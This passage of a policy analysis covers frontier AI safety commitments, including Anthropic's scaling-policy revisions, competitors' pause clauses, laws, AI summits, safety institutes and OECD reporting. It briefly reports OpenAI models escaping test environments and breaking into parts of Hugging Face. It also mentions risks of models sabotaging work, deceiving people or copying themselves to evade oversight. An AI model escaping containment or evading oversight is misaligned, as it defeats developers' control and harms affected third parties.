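Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep its existing third-level protections and to describe how it monitors models that could sabotage its work. Once a model can automate research, the company will also pursue a set of security and monitoring goals. Much of this was already under way, so these promises are shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard. The deeper promises are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

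Both of the remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

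These clauses do not cover a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. Three evenly matched companies could all adopt and follow these clauses without ever pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough to trigger a delay.

In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. A Risk Report covers every public model and some that the company uses only internally, and it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If that argument relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, but Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments".

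Verification is still limited. Outside reviewers check each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. If one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". The old exception already covered it, so the argument is a better reason for having a conditional promise than for writing a new one.

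Its other argument is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. For example, on 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. When it rewrote the policy two weeks later, it removed that threshold. The change could be seen as fixing a rule that rewarded wishful thinking, or as dropping a limit that Anthropic was about to reach. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

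In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the change to upset people who saw the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that the company had always been able to revise it. That is true, but it is also what critics object to, because a promise the company can revise at will does little to constrain it.

Williams and Freund had mixed views. Their first reaction was "rather negative", because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing such a model would have damaged its reputation more, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company admits that the risk is high but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new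 reports. They argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

Their view improved as they studied the reports and the roadmap. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

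If Anthropic would never have paused, dropping its promise to do so reduced restraint very little. But nobody had tested that assumption, and it has looked less certain since the company chose to delay a model nine months after dropping the promise.

### Four more versions in under five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. The April changes mostly strengthened it. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could pause even when the policy's clauses about competitors did not apply. The current text adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which commits it only to thinking about a pause. Version 3.2 was more substantial because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and required the trust to approve the reviewers.

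The later changes to the thresholds are harder to classify. Version 3.0 applied its threshold to models that could "significantly help" a team develop new biological or chemical weapons. Since May, the threshold has applied only to models that could replace the scarce world-class experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which seems a higher bar. But the weapons now need only threaten harm comparable to Covid-19, whereas the earlier text required far greater harm.

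The July text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed on grounds of acceleration if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Its reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Because the same threshold now defines a "highly capable" model, the change also narrows the two promises to delay and the case in which outside review is automatic.

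Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to a fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, but Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

So far Anthropic seems to be keeping its new promises. It published a Risk Report in August, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it met a safeguard-testing goal almost three months early. Anthropic both chose these goals and reported its own progress on them. It also plans to have a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

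### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

By April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also had clauses that took their rivals' conduct into account. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework listed pausing development or deployment as a possible response if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company revised the framework, presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and saying that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made much the same change a year later.

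OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Requiring public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had adjusted its requirements.

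In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model with a "critical" risk it could not reduce. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own did not meet that definition.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

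Anthropic still received the highest grades both overall (C+) and for its safety framework (B-). Mistral and DeepSeek, which had no published framework, failed in that area. A company that has weakened a detailed policy can therefore outrank one that never made a promise. This seems fair as a comparison of current practice, but it is weak evidence of whether promises last.

The institute also campaigns on AI, and in October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. One of the reviewers heads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. These choices could affect the grades, but the finding on pause pledges is based on published texts that anyone can compare. Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to Anthropic,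 describe the change in its policy similarly.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

A month after the index appeared, OpenAI gave the best evidence so far that a framework can restrain a company. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra and was pausing some internal work on the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never paused such work over safety before.

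OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some news reports described Astra as already rated critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers only to preliminary evidence that it "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI therefore slowed down before settling on a rating, although Anthropic's argument about incentives implies that a company in its position would avoid declaring a problem.

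The framework was probably not the only cause. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but that the incident had made the work more urgent. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped a restricted environment. The September pause followed an accident rather than the crossing of a threshold. Outsiders also rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the length and scope of these pauses.

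Anthropic responded in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November it announced its own delay of at least six weeks to improve the security and alignment of its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

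Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company delayed training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that it delayed the release. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one.

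Amodei said no incident had forced Anthropic's decision to delay. The company's policy did not clearly require it either. A developer can evidently slow down without a binding promise to do so. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and will decide when it ends, so outsiders have no standard for judging it. The delay did not appear to hurt the company with investors, as its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

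Amodei still rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation to limit how fast companies use AI to build more capable AI, which partly answers GovAI's objection that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next. Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days.

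### Which promises the law now enforces

California, New York and the European Union have all built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, and it bars materially misleading statements about their compliance. A company that breaks its published framework can therefore be fined, where previously it would only have been embarrassed.

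SB 53 does much less to stop developers from weakening their commitments. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's permission. It also chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so much of its Responsible Scaling Policy may remain voluntary in practice.

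New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to the California law, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports and has no such prohibition.

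The EU code of practice comes closest to a pause commitment. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate them. Signatories promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. EU officials can challenge those criteria, a power that California's regulators lack, but the code sets no fixed capability level at which every developer must stop.

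## The AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

Companies choose the risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but governments once planned to help define them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out when a model's risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris, but no joint proposal appeared.

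Seoul was the second of four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and Switzerland will host a fifth in 2027. The series has no secretariat, and its latest declaration does not mention severe risks. But the summits led to a network of government testing institutes and a regular scientific report, and both have been steadier than the declarations.

### Who signed, and what the texts said

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the resulting declaration as the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Neither country has consistently signed the declarations from later summits.

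| Text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Refused | Signed |
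| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organizations, then 89 and 2 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Brazil, China and Ireland signed the declaration at Bletchley but not the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. New Zealand then added its name to the Bletchley text in October 2024. The five changes among 29 signatories amount to churn of 17 percent in under seven months. That figure means less than it would for a banking alliance, because signing a declaration does not make a government a member of anything, and a country that skips one text can sign the next, as China did.

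China's absence in Seoul was less of a break than it looks, because the more demanding work had involved fewer governments from the start. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments met AI developers to discuss cooperation on testing models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. The same 11 signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

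In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign, as Business Standard reported, but gave different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

| Text | Wording on severe risk | Promised for the next summit | Result |
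|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To meet again in 2024 | Met in Seoul |
| Seoul ministers | "severe risks" from aiding chemical or biological weapons, or evading human control | Proposals on risk thresholds | No joint proposals |
| Paris | Credits the earlier summits' work on safety, adds nothing on severe risks | Nothing on severe risks | |
| New Delhi | "potential security aspects" | Nothing with a date | |

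Two similar phrases show the change in wording. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls deepening our understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent". The New Delhi text, which *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) prints in full, says that deepening our understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi text does not use the words "risk" or "safety". Instead, governments "take note" of several voluntary platforms and sets of principles, on subjects from worker retraining to energy efficiency.

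### How the pledge on risk thresholds lapsed

The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' statement promised less. The statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. It doesn't commit any government to adopt a threshold, and even if the ministers had done everything it describes, they would have produced only proposals to discuss.

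They did make a useful start by naming two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To set a threshold, they would have had to define "meaningfully". Anthropic's 2026 changes to its own weapons threshold show how much such wording matters.

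The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the new network of safety institutes agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility, but did not define how much risk was acceptable. The Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration a year later both left out thresholds. The pledge lapsed without any government withdrawing it or proposing a weaker one.

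Political turnover is part of the explanation. The British government that co-chaired the Seoul summit lost an election six weeks later. In December, South Korea's parliament impeached the president, who was the other co-chair. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But Canada, Japan, Singapore and most of the other signatories could have published proposals without any of these three governments.

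A better explanation is that nobody in particular was responsible, since the statement named no lead government, working group or draft date. Companies at the same summit had the same deadline for their safety frameworks, and most published something by around that date. Critics could name each company that missed the deadline, but they had no single government to blame when 27 countries and the EU missed theirs.

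The ministers also had a harder task than the companies. A company could describe what it already did, but governments would have had to agree on a scientific measure that barely existed, and a clear threshold might have obliged them to act against their own developers.

### A host instead of a secretariat

The host of each AI summit chooses its name and theme, prepares the text and pays most of the bill, then hands over to the next volunteer. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The series has no secretariat to keep a list of the promises made at the summits and ask governments about them.

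The next change of host shows how informal the arrangement is. After preparing with India, Switzerland announced in January 2026 that it was willing to host, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit a few weeks later (Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026)). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the event. The government has also appointed a delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit.

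Overlapping hosts give the summits some continuity. Britain co-chaired Seoul, India co-chaired Paris before hosting its own summit, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028, as Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reports. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a preparatory group for Paris that brought together 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months. These arrangements pass on experience of running a summit, but they don't give anyone the job of checking what happened to the last summit's promises. The series has only one of the five features of institutionalization, which is scheduled meetings.

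A summit's subject can change even under one host. In February 2026 the Swiss president said that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the theme was "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and lists two priorities, prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", the second of which brings back the word "safe". ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on consultations in Switzerland, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles without implementing them.

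### Did the wider agenda keep countries involved?

Critics say that rotating the host makes the summits drift, because each government wants a summit about its own priorities. The sequence of summits fits this criticism. India wanted to spread access to AI in poorer countries, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to AI's benefits. The agenda had begun to widen in Seoul, where the hosts put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Joe Biden was still president then, so the later change in US policy cannot explain why the widening began.

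The argument for a wider agenda is that most countries do not build frontier models and would have little reason to keep attending a summit about them. The rise in signatories supports this, from 29 at Bletchley to 91 for the New Delhi declaration, including Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which signed late (Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026)).

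The defence is much weaker for the countries that matter most to frontier AI. The United States, Britain and China all signed the Bletchley text, which had the strongest language on catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain did not sign the broader Paris statement, and Britain objected partly because it said too little about security. All three signed the New Delhi declaration, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments. They seem to have returned more because the declaration required little of them than because its agenda was broad.

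A summit can add subjects to its agenda without dropping others. The Seoul ministers added innovation and inclusivity and still wrote the most specific passage on severe risks in any of the declarations.

Rotating hosts explain only part of the drift. The British and American safety institutes and their international network have no rotating host, yet all three removed "safety" from their names in 2025. The rotation probably explains why the summit agenda grew, but changes of government, above all in Washington, better explain why the language on severe risk disappeared.

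### The safety institutes and their joint tests

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit to test advanced models and do research, and the United States announced its own the same week. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their "shared ambition" to form an international network. They did so within six months, when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

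The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' statement, while Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU. China and India are not members. The members listed in July 2026 were the same ten as at the launch. The United States has stayed despite President Trump's order in January 2026 to leave dozens of other international bodies.

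Members have run three joint testing exercises:

1. In late 2024 they tried out a common method on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts.
2. In an exercise led by Singapore, they tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. Protection tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.
3. In mid-2025 they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

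The main aim of the exercises was to learn how to test models, and in particular why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. None of the exercises checked whether a company or government was keeping a promise. The British and American institutes came closer to that in late 2024, when they jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Governments and developers had discussed this kind of cooperation at Bletchley, but it depended on companies agreeing to provide access.

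### New names and narrower mandates

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. The narrower mandate still covered most of the severe risks that the Seoul ministers had named.

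The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for cyber and biological risks under voluntary agreements with developers. But it also has to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies' commercial interests by resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to them.

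The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, report that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. Britain became its coordinator. The British announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, linked the work to public trust, adoption of AI and new jobs, but did not mention severe risks.

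The network's new name is weak evidence of decay, because its work continued in 2026. Early in the year the British institute, AISI, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which set out what members agreed on, including that evaluators should state what they are testing for and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. AISI also said the network would produce more detailed guidance later in the year. Members met in Seoul in July, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not understate them.

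The network kept this modest promise on time. The guidance is also shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it describes how to run a test but not what a government or company should do about a bad result. Members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being measured could lead to harm, although the thresholds that the ministers wanted would have needed one.

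The network may have survived because it requires little of its members. It asks the United States for expertise that the American center already has, and the 2026 guidance builds on a document from the center's parent agency. Each government pays for its own institute, so no member can disable the network by withholding dues, as the United States could with the UN climate secretariat. But the network can do only what its national institutes are allowed to do, and it had no separate mandate when the United States and Britain changed their institutes' mandates.

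### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. The UK government told Parliament that the report was meant to build a shared understanding of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It reviews the evidence and does not recommend policies. Bengio's team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The team also published two shorter updates between the full editions.

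Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, and about 100 experts contributed. The United States did not back the second edition, but it was still published because the advisers comment on drafts while the chair and writers decide the content. In the UN's climate science panel, governments approve the main summary line by line, which gives the findings more political weight but also gives each government a chance to delay them.

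In consecutive paragraphs of the Seoul ministerial statement, the same governments looked forward to the final scientific report before the Paris summit and set the ambition of having threshold proposals by the same date. The report arrived about two weeks before the summit, but the threshold proposals never arrived. The report had a chair, writers and a small secretariat at the British institute, while the thresholds had none of these. This unusually close comparison is some of the better evidence that a standing body helps, although describing what experts know about a danger is also easier than getting governments to agree on how much of it to accept.

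### The United Nations as a rival home

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and are to report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other groups to discuss the panel's findings and the rules AI might need. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

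The panel overlaps with Bengio's report, since both summarize evidence without telling governments what to do. But the panel covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its dangers, and it has a formal mandate from the UN, to which almost every state belongs. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

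The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is almost twice as many countries as signed the New Delhi text, but attending a meeting commits a government to even less than signing a declaration. Severe risks were again prominent in the speeches. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres warning that "we may be the last generation" able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister speaking for about 40 countries, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.

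Unlike the summits, the UN has permanent staff and does not need a new host to volunteer every year. Its membership is also stable, but as with the UN's cyber forums, that is weak evidence of commitment. Its greater weakness is American opposition, which matters because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing split between the United States and China, which the Bletchley Declaration had briefly brought together. The UN plans to hold its second dialogue in New York in 2027, the same year as the Geneva summit.

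## The Hiroshima Process reports: voluntary disclosure by AI developers

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, gave the OECD the job of collecting reports on how AI developers apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. The AI summits, which produced a separate set of promises, have no secretariat to ask participants what they did about them. Companies have been able to report to the OECD since February 2025. The OECD publishes every report in full but does not score the reports or check whether they are true. The second round of reporting has been larger than the first, but more than a third of the first reporters had not filed again by the end of November 2026.

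### The code and the questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and their ministers adopted its code of conduct that December. The code lists 11 actions for organizations that develop advanced AI, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognize AI-generated content. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to work out how to do this. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial of the OECD's draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organizations in ten countries.

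The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The most thorough outside review is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which the Brookings Institution published. They count 39 questions in seven areas:

1. Risk identification and evaluation, including how the company tests a model before release.
2. Risk management and information security, including how it protects model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.
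3. Transparency about what its systems can do, where they fail and how they performed in tests.
4. Governance and incident management.
5. Ways of telling users that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated content.
6. Research and investment in safety.
7. Work on wider human interests, such as education and the UN's development goals.

The Hiroshima Process reports cover many of the same subjects as the 2023 White House commitments. The main difference is that companies answer a common set of questions on one public website.

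Each company confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat then checks that the organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. The OECD may remove an organization from its public listing if it goes more than a year without reporting or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But nobody is assigned to look for contradictions, so the OECD would probably have to learn of one from the press or a whistleblower.

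The Hiroshima Process rules require a report at least every 12 months, but in its public announcements the OECD only "invited" organizations to update their reports annually. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention disagree on a similar question, whether their annual declarations are mandatory.

### Who reported, and who reported again

Thirteen companies had pledged to report when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The deadline was 15 April 2025, and reports from 12 of them were online by 23 April. Amazon's appeared on 31 October, six and a half months late.

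The counts below come from the OECD's public list of reports and its announcements.

| Date | Event | Reports in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | The framework opens with 13 pledges | 0 |
| Late April 2025 | The OECD announces the first reports | 19 |
| September 2025 | The OECD publishes its analysis | 20 |
| 31 December 2025 | The first round ends | 25 |
| 28 May 2026 | Version 2.0 opens with more than 50 pledges | 0 |
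| 2 October 2026 | The OECD publishes the second round's first reports | 31 |
| 30 November 2026 | Latest count | 35 |

The OECD asked companies to submit second-round reports by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It received 31 between June and September, so at most 31 met the deadline. By November, it had extended the deadline for the same analysis to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The extension may bring in more reports, but it also means that companies lost nothing by missing the September deadline.

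Sixteen of the 25 first-round reporters filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The nine that had not were ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. Five of these (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May to use the new form. All nine had gone more than a year without reporting, which is grounds for removal under the OECD's rules.

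Of the 16 companies that filed a second report, 14 were late, taking at least 13 months. The other two, Hitachi and Infosys, had first reported near the end of 2025 and filed again within 12 months. The OECD is partly to blame for the delays, because the new form was not ready until late May 2026, when most of the first reports were already more than a year old.

Of the 35 second-round reporters, 19 were new, while nine of the 25 first-round reporters had not filed again. Together, these 28 changes amount to churn of 112 percent of the first-round total, far higher than in any other regime examined so far. Most of the churn came from new reporters, and some of the nine may still file, so the figure is not a reliable sign of collapse.

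Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, whereas no French organization reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports. Host governments seem to recruit their own companies, much as the host of an AI summit shapes its agenda. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and its government has shown less interest in international AI commitments.

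Pledges have also become a worse guide to who will report. All 13 original pledgers eventually did. Of the roughly 55 organizations that the OECD (2026) names as having pledged to use version 2.0, only about 20 had filed by the end of November. Pledging at a launch event takes little effort, and six months later a company can still say that its report is on the way.

### The developers that are missing

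| Developer | First round | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Amazon | Reported late | Pledged, no report |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral | No report | Pledged, no report |
| Meta, Nvidia, xAI | No report | No report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Not eligible | Not eligible |

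Only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have filed a Hiroshima report. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not, though they signed both the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord with President Trump.

The Chinese developers have a better reason for not reporting, because they are ineligible. Organizations can report only if their country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues point out that the rule also excludes companies from 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima process, and they recommend opening the framework to all 13. One of these countries is the United Arab Emirates, where two of the Seoul signatories are based.

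Knowing about the framework does not seem to be enough to make an organization use it. Of the seventeen organizations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire, fewer than half filed reports in the first round.

### What a reader can learn from Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has an answer to all 39 questions, so it is complete in the sense that the OECD checks. But more than 30 of the answers only direct the reader to Anthropic's website, usually to a section of its "Transparency Hub".

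A few of the reports contain specific information. Anthropic reported that it uses incident reports to identify risks, that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, and that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. It also reported signing an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

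The answer on security is less useful. The question has five parts, including how the company protects unreleased model weights, how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with one sentence naming two sections of its website. Someone reading only the report could not tell whether Anthropic has an insider threat programme.

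Links also make it harder to tell whether a promise has lasted. A dated report should preserve what a company said at the time, so that others can compare it with what the company says later. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy at least six times since it filed its report, and dropped its pause commitment in one of those revisions. Someone who follows the report's links in late 2026 will probably find a different policy from the one the report described in April 2025.

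In Anthropic's defence, its system cards contain far more detail than would fit in a questionnaire, and sending readers to them is not concealment. The practice was not unusual either. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, made extensive use of outside links. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies with fewer staff to write the answers. They recommend putting the information in the report itself, even if that means copying and pasting.

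### What the first round showed

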